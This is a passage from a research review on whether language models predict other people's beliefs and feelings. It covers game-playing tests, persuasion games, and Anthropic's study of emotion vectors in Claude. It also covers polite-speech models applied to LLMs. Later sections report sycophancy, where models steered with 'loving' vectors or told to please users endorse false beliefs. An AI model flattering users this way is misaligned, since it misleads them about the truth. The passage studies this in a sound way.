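LLaMA-2 70B predicted almost all of its partner's moves but played about as badly as someone choosing at random. An even mix of moves is the textbook strategy for rock-paper-scissors because no opponent can exploit it, but it makes no sense against a partner who only plays rock. The model seems to have had a good forecast but kept playing from habit.

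Telling Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play did not fully solve the problem. In Riemer and colleagues' test, the model still lost 0.238 points per round, nearly three times as much as the table-based learner, which had to learn from experience. The pattern was similar in two other games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

The last row of the table shows a reasoning model, a type trained to write out its working at length before answering. It played nearly perfectly but predicted its partner's moves much less accurately than the older models did. So a model can also act well towards someone while answering questions about them badly.

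The reasoning model did not always play well against partners who responded to its earlier moves. It did very well in the Battle of the Sexes but lost 0.906 points per round at rock, paper, scissors, close to random play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its regret was 4.789, compared with 0.248 for the table-based learner. A person in a conversation is more like these partners than like the one who always plays rock, because what she says next depends on what the model has just said.

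The right response in ordinary conversation can also depend on what the speaker knows. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested this with situations such as someone asking "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know it's broken, this is a request, and the listener should explain the problem. If both know, it is probably a real question about whether the window still opens. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, often chose a response that didn't fit what the characters believed.

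### Finding out what someone wants

A model playing rock, paper, scissors can see its partner's moves, but it often can't see what a user wants from a conversation and may have to ask. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a persuasion game to test this in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They define planning theory of mind as the ability to intervene on another agent's mental states to bring about some action.

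The persuader wants the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target is missing four. In one game, the target favours proposal C and the persuader wants A. The target likes fast development, so it helps to mention that A speeds development up and that C makes AI less safe. But if the persuader adds that B increases both speed and trust, the target will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

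The target in this version is a simple program that chooses whatever best fits its assigned preferences and the facts it has. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information. The persuader can see the target's facts and preferences in the Revealed condition but has to ask about them in the Hidden condition.

The original study compared 124 people with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), ran the same test on o3, a later model. In the Revealed condition, people succeeded in 22% of games, o1-preview in 78% and o3 in 65%. In the Hidden condition, people succeeded in 29% and o3 in 6%. Neither model did reliably better there than 10%, the researchers' generous estimate of chance.

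People and o3 also behaved differently when they weren't told the target's mental state. On average, people asked 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. Moore and colleagues suggest that people were filling in a causal model of the target, while o3 relied on learned associations that work only when the relevant facts are stated. They also list other explanations, such as weak multi-step planning or trouble with a partner who reveals so little. People didn't do very well either, and some never won a game.

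The follow-up replaced the program with human targets, and o3's disadvantage disappeared. When the targets played a role with assigned preferences, o3 succeeded in 51% of Hidden games and human persuaders in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. When targets acted on their own values, the figures were 43% and 37%. When the targets' knowledge and values were revealed, o3 was clearly ahead in both experiments, by 66% to 35% in the first and 94% to 54% in the second. Some of these percentages come from only about 18 to 60 games.

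o3 did this while asking few questions, an average of 0.4 per Hidden game in the role-playing experiment. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have persuaded the original program, given the same information, in only 2% of those games. The human targets almost never chose worse than the program would have. But they volunteered information, and when two options looked equally good to them they could side with the persuader, whereas the program always stuck with its first choice.

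This result matters when inferring from a reply's apparent effects that the model predicted them. If o3 can change people's minds without working out what they know and value, a chatbot can presumably comfort people without predicting how each of them will react. Users who explain their feelings unprompted and are inclined to take a reply kindly would make up for much that the model had not inferred.

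### Newer models acting on others' beliefs

None of these studies tested a model newer than o3 in the Hidden condition, but other tests cover later models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the model has to create a belief instead of inferring one, as it does in the Sally story. It does this by moving people and objects. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, it could put them there together, send Liam out and then move Ava somewhere else.

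GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals over 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants. On goals involving false beliefs, the participants scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They had all passed two easy versions of the task beforehand and used a drag-and-drop display. Their success varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

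Slater and colleagues made a question-and-answer version of every task, which allows a direct comparison of literal and functional ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief goals were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. GPT-5 showed no clear difference, so it could use what it could report, at least in this small simulated world. Every model and the human group were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

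*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that depends on noticing what a partner doesn't know. Two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. A baker and a chemist might see "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "mixture" is the natural choice because it relates to both. If only the chemist knows the other's profession, both should pick "bread". If neither knows, the neutral word "time" is the best choice.

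Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected in nearly all games of the first two kinds. Most of the other thirteen models, which were smaller, did so in only 20% to 30% of games when knowledge was one-sided. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Players usually erred by picking the word that suited their own profession. The researchers decided which word was right by analysing the game, and real people might not always agree that "time" is the obvious choice.

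A model giving feedback on a poem could make the same error by predicting the poet's reaction to criticism from its own assumptions about what poets want. The improvement from an explicit prompt suggests that some models can reason about what a partner doesn't know but don't always do so by default. Test questions that directly concern another person's state of mind provide such a prompt, which a user sharing a poem normally doesn't.

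The lowest scores come from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which two or more agents attempt tasks in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't and can send few messages. In one failure, an agent opens a fridge as required but never tells the teammates who need to know this to do their part. On the 150 hard tasks, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-Pro, succeeded in all three attempts at any task. The models averaged 45.0% on direct questions about what the other agents knew.

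These two figures exaggerate the gap, because one requires three successes in a row and the other is an average over single attempts. Averaged the same way, success at the hard tasks was about 5%, still far below 45%. But the low scores for action were partly a result of how the researchers produced the hard tasks. They showed a task-writing model examples that were mostly tasks current models had failed. The pattern was mixed on the standard tasks, where Gemini-Pro completed tasks in 39.2% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

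The gap between what language models report and how they act evidently varies. It was extreme in LLaMA-2 and absent in GPT-5 on Slater's tasks, and its direction can change with task difficulty. Asking a model about a user's state of mind therefore can't replace testing how it treats that user. A model that answers such questions poorly may still take her state of mind into account in its replies.

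### From beliefs to feelings

Nearly all these functional tests concern beliefs, because the correct answers can be computed. Slater's simulator can compute what Liam believes from which rooms he has been in, and the persuasion program's choice follows from simple arithmetic. No comparable rule determines how a poet will feel about a list of faults, so someone would have to ask the poet. Riemer and colleagues' definition includes emotions among the things a model might predict, but they note that an agent's actions may not fully reveal its emotional state.

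Beliefs and wishes are also only the starting point of appraisal. Sam believes the bag contains chocolate and wants chocolate, so we can predict that finding popcorn will be an unwelcome surprise. Whether she is crushed, mildly annoyed or amused depends on how much she cared, whom she blames and whether she can easily get chocolate elsewhere. A model could track every belief in the story correctly and still misjudge her reaction. The persuasion game comes closest to including these factors because its target has likes and dislikes, but these have only three levels (for, against and indifferent), and the outcome is a choice of policy rather than an emotional reaction.

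GPT-5's success at planting beliefs is therefore good evidence of one ability needed to predict how someone will feel, but little evidence of the others. Researchers could test those with cases where the facts and everyone's beliefs about them stay the same, only the hearer's likely feelings differ, and the model has to decide what to say. Polite speech offers many such cases, because a speaker who knows exactly what is wrong with a poem still has to decide how much criticism the poet can bear.

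## How emotions are represented inside the model

If a model represents how a poet feels, some pattern in its activations should change with her feelings, and altering that pattern should change what the model writes.

The most detailed search for such patterns so far is an April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

### Building the emotion vectors

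A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond to directions in this space, which researchers call vectors. The more a text has to do with a concept, the further its activations lie in that concept's direction.

Sofroniew and colleagues wanted a vector for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". They built the vectors in four steps:

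1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, 205,200 in all. One topic was a chef who gets a harsh review. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about a nervous character had to rely on things like sweaty palms.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
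3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction.
4. Activations also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion. To find this variation, the researchers recorded activations on deliberately emotionless dialogues and identified the main directions in which they varied, enough to account for half of the variance. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector.

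In symbols, the vector for emotion *e* is

v_e = (I − UUᵀ)(μ_e − μ),

where μ_e is the average activation for that emotion, μ is the average over all 171 emotions, and the columns of U are the directions from the neutral dialogues. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ removes the part that lies along those directions. To see how active an emotion is at some point in a text, one measures how closely the activations there line up with v_e.

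The vectors passed several basic checks. A message that described a dog's death that morning but didn't mention sadness activated the "sad" vector. Adding a vector to the model's activations while it completed "He feels" made the matching emotion word more probable. The main axis along which the vectors vary correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second axis correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, since much simpler models of word meaning might produce a similar one.

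### The user's feeling and the tone of the reply

A sad message usually gets a sympathetic reply, so an active "sad" vector could reflect either the message or the reply. To tell which, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a reply would probably express. In one, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The researchers measured how active the vectors were at the punctuation that ends the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", which is the last token before the reply.

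Measurements at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those at the colon just before the reply, so the model was not simply carrying the user's emotion over into its reply. The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the measurements over those tokens. This average correlated at 0.87 with the measurements at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. Much of a reply's emotional tone can therefore be measured before the model writes the first word.

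This fits the idea that the model prepares a tone suited to the user, but the tone could still come from habit. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, including those of someone whose boss had fired them after fifteen years and someone who had just learned that honey never spoils. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses. It would presumably do the same for someone who shared a clumsy poem, whether or not it predicted anything about the poet.

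### A danger the user hasn't noticed

In another test, a user writes that they feel great because the Tylenol (paracetamol) they just took has stopped their pain, and asks for help getting more. Only the dose differs between the two versions of the message. It is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening.

At that digit, the early layers show no clear difference between the messages. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, and the difference is especially large at the colon before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that in a similar message about back pain, the "afraid" vector became steadily more active as the dose rose, while "calm" became less active.

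The user is equally cheerful at both doses, so the vector isn't measuring the mood they express. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. This resembles the first part of appraisal, because the model represents what the dose means for the user, who doesn't know it yet.

It is less clear whose terror the vector represents, if anyone's. It might mean that the situation is frightening, that a worried reply is coming, or that the user will be frightened when they learn of the danger. The last would be a forecast of the user's emotions. Raising the dose makes all three more likely, so the experiment doesn't show which one the vector represents.

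### Keeping two speakers apart

To respond well to someone, a model has to distinguish that person's emotion from the one it is expressing. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this using dialogues in which they randomly assigned each speaker an emotion, for example pairing an excited human with a melancholy assistant. They computed two sets of vectors for each speaker's emotions, one from that speaker's own turns and one from the other speaker's turns.

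The vectors for the present speaker's emotions were much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so were the vectors for the other speaker's emotions. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for a given emotion were nearly at right angles, so the model can represent "I am sad" and "you are sad" largely independently. Relabelling the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar vectors. The model apparently represents the user's feelings with the same directions it uses for anyone else in a conversation.

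The researchers then steered the model with these vectors while it answered "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker "afraid" vector, the model wrote as if frightened and asked for help, while with the other-speaker version it told the user they were safe. The other-speaker "angry" vector made it apologize.

So a representation of what the other person feels can influence what the model says to them, which goes beyond habit. But this feeling is one the person supposedly already has, and a model could learn to apologise to angry people without predicting that an apology will calm them. The steered replies were also erratic. The reassuring one included the phrase "I'm here with me, in this room", and the other-speaker "calm" vector produced a gushing complaint about people who are "just friends".

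Similarities between the two speakers' emotion vectors suggest how one speaker's emotion prompts a response in the other. The other-speaker "angry" vector is most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". High arousal in one speaker tends to go with low arousal in the other (r = −0.47), as when someone speaks calmly to a person who is panicking. Pleasantness shows no such relation. Some pairings would not help a user, since the present-speaker vectors closest to the other speaker's "nervous" are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". Sofroniew and colleagues caution that Claude wrote the dialogues, so some of these patterns may come from quirks in how it pairs emotions.

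### Turning warmth up and down

Steering also affected how readily the model agreed with users. In Anthropic's sycophancy test, users make claims that are very unlikely to be true, and a good reply pushes back without being unkind. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

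In one example, a user says their paintings predict the future and they are now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explains how coincidences can seem meaningful and suggests sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With the "loving" vector added at a tenth of the activations' typical size, Claude calls the paintings "a profound gift" and suggests painting sunrises. With the vector subtracted at the same strength, it gives much the same explanation as it does without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted instead, it swears and orders the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

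The "loving" vector can thus affect both whether the model challenges a false belief and how kindly it does so. These effects are causal, though Goldenberg and Gross (2026) dispute in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* whether they amount to functional emotions.

The steering results still don't show that the model predicted flattery would please the painter. By adding warmth directly, the researchers bypassed whatever normally determines how warm a reply will be. That could be a prediction of the user's reaction or a learned link between fragile-sounding people and gentle language. Steering would have the same effect in either case.

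The base model and the finished model replied differently to a user who had stopped talking to most people because the AI understood them better. The base model's reply expressed honour at the user's trust before raising any concern, while the finished model's reply opened with worry. Across many messages, post-training made vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The shift was nearly the same for neutral messages as for emotionally charged ones (r = 0.90), which looks more like a general change of manner than an adjustment to what each user would feel.

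### Looking for a lasting record

The emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. They don't persist the way sadness does in someone who gets terrible news and then reads a cheerful sentence. When Claude writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a separate representation of a character's emotion that would be present at every token, whether or not the emotion was relevant there. They generated dialogues in which a character openly expressed an emotion, hid it, or felt it while talking about something else. They then trained a classifier on the model's activations during that character's turns to identify which of fifteen emotions the character had.

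The classifier was right between 39% and 83% of the time on new dialogues of the same kinds, depending on the kind, compared with 7% for guessing. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of their generated dialogues.

The model may have no lasting record of a person's emotions, or it may store one in a form that a simple classifier can't read. It may also not need one, because transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use a mechanism called attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. In texts about two people with different emotions, a later mention of one person reactivated the vector for that person's emotion. A model giving feedback on a poem could likewise retrieve the poet's nervousness whenever it became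 relevant, and a researcher who measured at some other token might find no sign of it.

The search did find vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker doesn't show. The anger vector activates when people who have good reason to be angry say they aren't. Steering the model with the sadness vector made a bereaved character answer a friend's offer of help with "I'm fine." Sofroniew and colleagues think these vectors represent hiding an emotion rather than the emotion itself.

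### Emotions in open models

Researchers had found emotion-related activations in open models before Anthropic's study. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes, which are small networks that used the activations of Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 models to classify text as neutral or as one of six basic emotions. The texts were about 400,000 Reddit comments, some rewritten or invented by a language model.

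The probe for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, identified the emotion correctly 72% of the time, while the model was right 51% of the time when asked to name it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 81% and 79%. Small models may therefore hold information about emotion that they can't put into words. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on the answer key's labels and the models were not. A larger Qwen model produced those labels, and some look wrong. For example, the paper presents "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as a sad message.

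Zhang and Zhong could also read the user's original emotion from activations hundreds of tokens into the model's reply, and for longer with anger and fear than with joy. This is compatible with the failed search for a lasting record, because a reply to a frightened person tends to keep reassuring them, so a probe could detect the user's emotion from the reply's wording. Zhang and Zhong suggest a similar explanation for why negative emotions remain readable for longer.

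In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied which components of a model give a reply its emotional tone. They gave LLaMA-3.2-3B short accounts of everyday events and told it to reply with anger, sadness or one of four other emotions. They then ranked its neurons and attention heads by how much each pushed the activations towards the requested emotion. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer produced most of the possible drop in that emotion, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

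The researchers assembled the most influential components into a "circuit" for each emotion. Stimulating a circuit made the model write in the chosen emotion 99.65% of the time without any instruction to do so, compared with 91% for ordinary steering. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary steering worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training caused the low rates.

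These circuits control how a reply sounds, regardless of what the user feels. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model has to respond angrily to a user whose brainstorming session went well. A model could have circuits that do this very well without representing how the user would react to such an answer.

Work on empathy directions has the same limitation, and it also shows that finding a direction doesn't guarantee control over behaviour. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports detection scores of 0.96 to 1.00 in three small models, where 0.5 is chance. Steering succeeded 62% of the time in one model and 65% in another. In the third, steering towards empathy succeeded 94% of the time, but the output broke down when the researchers steered away from it. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) likewise reports at most partial changes in automated empathy scores.

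One reason may be that empathy isn't a single property. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) treats expressing warmth, conveying understanding and asking about the other person's experience as separate mechanisms. It derives a vector for each by subtracting the average activations for low-empathy replies from those for high-empathy replies. The vectors describe qualities of a reply, and a reply can have all of them and still annoy the person who gets it.

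### Does the map replicate?

Claude's activations are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the Anthropic experiments exactly. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the published method to Gemma 2 27B, a base model from Google. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories, this time for Gemma to process.

Gemma's map of emotions looked similar to Claude's. Its main axis correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The arousal axis also matched people's ratings about as well as Claude's did, but it appeared only with the full set of 171 emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Since Gemma had no training as an assistant, a model can evidently learn such a map from pretraining alone. Part of the map is already present in the fixed numbers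 that represent each token before the network processes any context, and that part may reflect little more than which words tend to occur together.

Individual activations were harder to interpret. The vectors did respond to emotional passages, but the most active token did not reliably show where the emotion was. For 53% of the vectors, the strongest response in a large collection of documents was to a number, punctuation mark, blank space or function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

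The findings about users remain largely unreplicated. Hollowell tested whether activations at the end of a user's message would identify the emotion in twelve short scenarios, and by the strict criterion they identified none. After Hollowell adjusted for each vector's usual level of activity, the right emotion was among the top fifteen in all twelve scenarios. Hollowell treats this result as only suggestive because the adjustment was made after seeing the first result. The replication did not include the steering experiments.

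### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray even though the bones don't use that information.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in two small Qwen2.5 models. They computed vectors for eight emotions, and a probe given only a tweet's scores on these vectors classified the tweet as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. They then removed the emotion directions from the models' activations and asked the models to do the same classification.

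Any large change to a network's activations can impair it, so Khan and colleagues compared removing the emotion directions with removing random directions that changed the activations by the same total amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones did, and the larger model's by 1.1 points more. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and could have been due to chance.

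The models seem to have relied only slightly on directions that revealed the answer 90% of the time. Or they may hold the same information elsewhere in their activations and not need this copy. Removing a direction can't replace adding one, or the reverse, because removal shows whether the model needs the direction, while addition shows whether the direction can affect behaviour.

Another weakness is that strong steering can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. When Sofroniew and colleagues strongly steered Claude with the "blissful" vector, it described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". With even stronger steering, its response went off topic. The sycophancy experiments used much weaker steering.

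A probe's label doesn't establish what the probe represents. Researchers name a probe "terrified" because of the stories used to build its vector. They need further tests to distinguish whether it represents the user's fear, the assistant's, or nobody's in particular.

### Present feelings and future ones

Together these studies provide good evidence that language models represent the emotion in what someone has already written and the tone of the reply they are about to write. Neither representation is a forecast of how the user will feel after reading that reply.

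The tone of a reply is a poor guide to its emotional effect on the reader. A frank list of a poem's faults has the same tone whether the poet can still revise it before a deadline or has already had it engraved, but activations that represent a forecast of the poet's reaction would differ between the two cases.

A natural test would be to measure the other-speaker vectors after each of several candidate replies, before the user has answered, and check whether they match how the user then reports feeling. None of these studies does this, and perhaps nobody has yet.

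In the closest recent work, models write out their predictions in words. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant drafts a message, predicts how the user will reply, and revises the draft if it expects the user to be unsatisfied. The user sees only the final version. In *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), a model predicts a therapy client's stage of readiness to change, not their emotions, after a particular message from the therapist. Both methods require the model to make a prediction, so they can't show whether models make such predictions without being asked.

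## Choosing words by how the listener will feel

Speakers seldom aim only to spare someone's feelings. Someone who thinks a poem is bad may want the poet to feel good but also to know the truth, and these aims call for different words. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler et al., 2020) presents a mathematical model of how people settle this conflict. The speaker in the model scores each possible remark partly by how good the listener would feel on hearing it, which is a simple emotional forecast.

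### The polite-speech model

In the main example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann has a rating *s* in mind and has to choose a remark *u*. The model builds up her choice through two kinds of listener and two kinds of speaker:

1. The **literal listener** takes words at face value. He starts with every rating equally likely and favours those that fit the remark: P₀(s | u) ∝ fit(u, s) × P(s). Yoon and colleagues estimated how well each phrase fits each rating by asking 51 people.
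2. The **first-order speaker** chooses a remark for its effect on the literal listener. She puts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on informing him and 1 − *w* on pleasing him.
3. The **pragmatic listener** knows that speakers may be kind as well as honest. When he hears "amazing", he considers that the poem may be good and also that Ann may be being nice. He infers the rating and her weight together: P₁(s, w | u) ∝ P(u | s, w) × P(s) × P(w), where P(u | s, w) describes the first-order speaker.
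4. The **second-order speaker** chooses a remark for its effect on the pragmatic listener. Because he draws conclusions about her motives, she also has to think about how the remark makes her look.

The second-order speaker, who represents Ann, has three goals, and each has a formula:

- Informational utility is U_inf = ln P₁(s | u), the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true rating. It is 0 if he is certain of the truth and falls as the truth seems less likely to him.
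- Social utility is U_soc = Σₛ P₁(s | u) × V(s), where V(s) is how good it feels to have earned rating *s*. It is the value the listener would expect his work to have after hearing the remark.
- Presentational utility is U_pres = ln P₁(w | u). It is high if the remark convinces the listener that the speaker has a particular balance *w* between honesty and kindness, whatever her real balance is.

The total is the weighted sum a × U_inf + b × U_soc + c × U_pres, minus a small penalty for longer remarks. The speaker picks each remark with a probability proportional to exp(α × total). When α is large, she nearly always picks the one with the highest total.

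Social utility accounts for the listener's feelings. It is a simple version of the third-person appraisal that Ong and colleagues describe, because the predicted feeling depends only on how good the listener now thinks his work is.

### A one-star cake

An invented example with the first-order speaker shows how the weights work. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the speaker is considering three remarks. Suppose the listener would draw these conclusions from them:

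| Remark | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.2 |
| "Great" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.43 |

If each extra star feels equally good and longer remarks cost nothing, then

utility = w × ln(probability of one star) + (1 − w) × expected rating.

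For "not amazing" at w = 0.5, this gives 0.5 × ln(0.3) + 0.5 × 2.2, or about 0.50. The results for three speakers are:

| Weight on honesty | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 | **−0.08** | −0.86 | −3.08 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.49 | **0.50** | 0.26 |
| w = 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.52 | **2.76** |

A speaker who cares mostly about honesty says "terrible", and one who cares mostly about the baker's feelings says "great". With these numbers, the hedged remark ranks first only when *w* is between about 0.45 and 0.50, and only narrowly at 0.50, so a speaker with both goals rarely has much reason to hedge.

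People often hedge, however, and Yoon and colleagues introduced the presentational goal to explain why. Saying "not amazing" doesn't inform or please the baker very much, but it suggests that the speaker cares about doing both.

### How people weigh the goals

Yoon and colleagues tested this on 202 people. Each read twelve scenarios in which Ann thought that a piece of work deserved between zero and three hearts and wanted to be informative, kind or both. The participants chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, they favoured remarks like "It wasn't terrible".

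The researchers then looked for the weights that best reproduced these choices:

| Ann's stated aim | Informing | Pleasing | Self-presentation | Balance she projects (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The weight on pleasing the listener rises when Ann wants to be kind, as it should. But the largest weight in every row is on how she comes across. When she wants to be both honest and kind, the weight on pleasing the listener is only 0.11.

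The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices. A version without the social goal, in which the speaker wants to inform and make a good impression but doesn't care how the listener feels, still explained 96%. A stricter comparison, which penalises needless flexibility, favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000. The data therefore support a separate concern for the listener's feelings, but a speaker who only wanted to look considerate would have chosen very similar words.

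### Fitting the model to language models

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the polite-speech model to study language models. The language model has to choose a remark, whereas in tests with white lies it usually has to explain what somebody else said.

The scenarios came from the original experiment, with ratings from one to five stars. In one, someone who knows a lot about baking tastes a friend's cake and privately gives it a star rating. The friend asks, "How did my cake taste?" and the language model picks one of eight remarks. To learn how the language model understood the remarks, Murthy and colleagues asked it separate yes-or-no questions about whether each remark would be true of each rating. They then inferred the weights that best explained its choices.

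They put the question in three ways: the language model had to predict what the taster would say, advise a user who had tasted the cake, or answer as the taster. In the terms of the earlier sections, the first version tests literal theory of mind and the last comes closest to testing functional theory of mind. The main results average over all three versions, which hides any difference between predicting a tactful remark and making one.

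The commercial models dated from late 2024 and early 2025 and came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Murthy and colleagues compared models that answered directly with reasoning models given a low or medium budget for reasoning before they answered. With no instructions about goals, the reasoning models projected more honesty. Their fitted *w*, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher by 0.23 with the low budget and by 0.21 with the medium one.

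Reasoning may not be the cause, because the comparisons with and without it used different models, such as o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o for OpenAI. The two reasoning budgets were tested on the same model, and the difference between them was not significant.

Giving the models a goal had large effects. Telling them to be informative raised their weight on information and the projected *w*. Telling them to make someone feel good sharply lowered the projected *w*, and when they had both goals they projected a more even balance. The same goals changed people's fitted weights less. Across the goals, the models' weights on information rose and fell much as people's did, but their weights on pleasing the listener and on self-presentation did not follow people's.

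Murthy and colleagues also predicted that a sycophantic speaker would put little weight on informing the listener or on the listener's actual feelings, but a lot on seeming kind. All three companies' models showed this pattern when instructed to make someone feel good "rather than give informative feedback". The change was sharpest between no reasoning and the low reasoning budget.

That is weaker evidence about sycophancy than it may seem, because the models were told to put pleasantness ahead of information. Murthy and colleagues suggest applying the method to models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which would be a better test.

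It is also hard to tell a wish to please from a wish to seem pleasing when there are only eight remarks to choose from, because a remark like "amazing" serves both. Telling them apart depends on smaller differences in how often a language model picks each phrase, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in a cognitive model this complex can be difficult to infer reliably.

In a second experiment, Murthy and colleagues tracked how the weights changed during preference training. They trained two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on pleasing the listener than data that emphasised following instructions and telling the truth. But the starting model mattered more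 than the data or the method, and Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout.

Model size probably matters too. Zhao reports in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduce key effects from computational work on politeness. The open models that Murthy and colleagues trained had about a tenth as many parameters.

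### Choosing as if feelings mattered

A good fit means that a language model chooses words much as a speaker who weighs a listener's feelings would, not that it works out what any listener would feel. Someone could read answers off an etiquette card that lists one suitable phrase for each number of stars. Fitting those answers would also produce a set of weights, which would describe the judgment of whoever wrote the card.

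A language model could have learned to write such a card from its training text, where human authors had already struck that balance. This would be habit, in the sense used in the poem example.

The check that Murthy and colleagues ran on their fit doesn't rule this out either. On choices they had set aside, the fitted weights gave an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This shows that the fitted weights capture something stable about each model's behaviour. But random weights are easy to beat, and a table of learned phrases might have predicted the choices equally well.

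The scenarios could hardly distinguish a speaker who considered the listener's feelings from one who ignored them, because they contain almost nothing about the listener. We learn only that he baked a cake and wants to know how it tasted. The rating and the speaker's goal vary between questions, but the listener's hopes and fears stay the same, so both speakers could give the same answers to every question.

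The polite-speech model doesn't represent such differences either, at least in the form that both studies used. Both set V(s) equal to the number of points or stars, so each additional point or star in the perceived rating makes every listener feel better by the same amount. Yoon and colleagues describe this as the simplest assumption and expect the real values to vary by culture and context.

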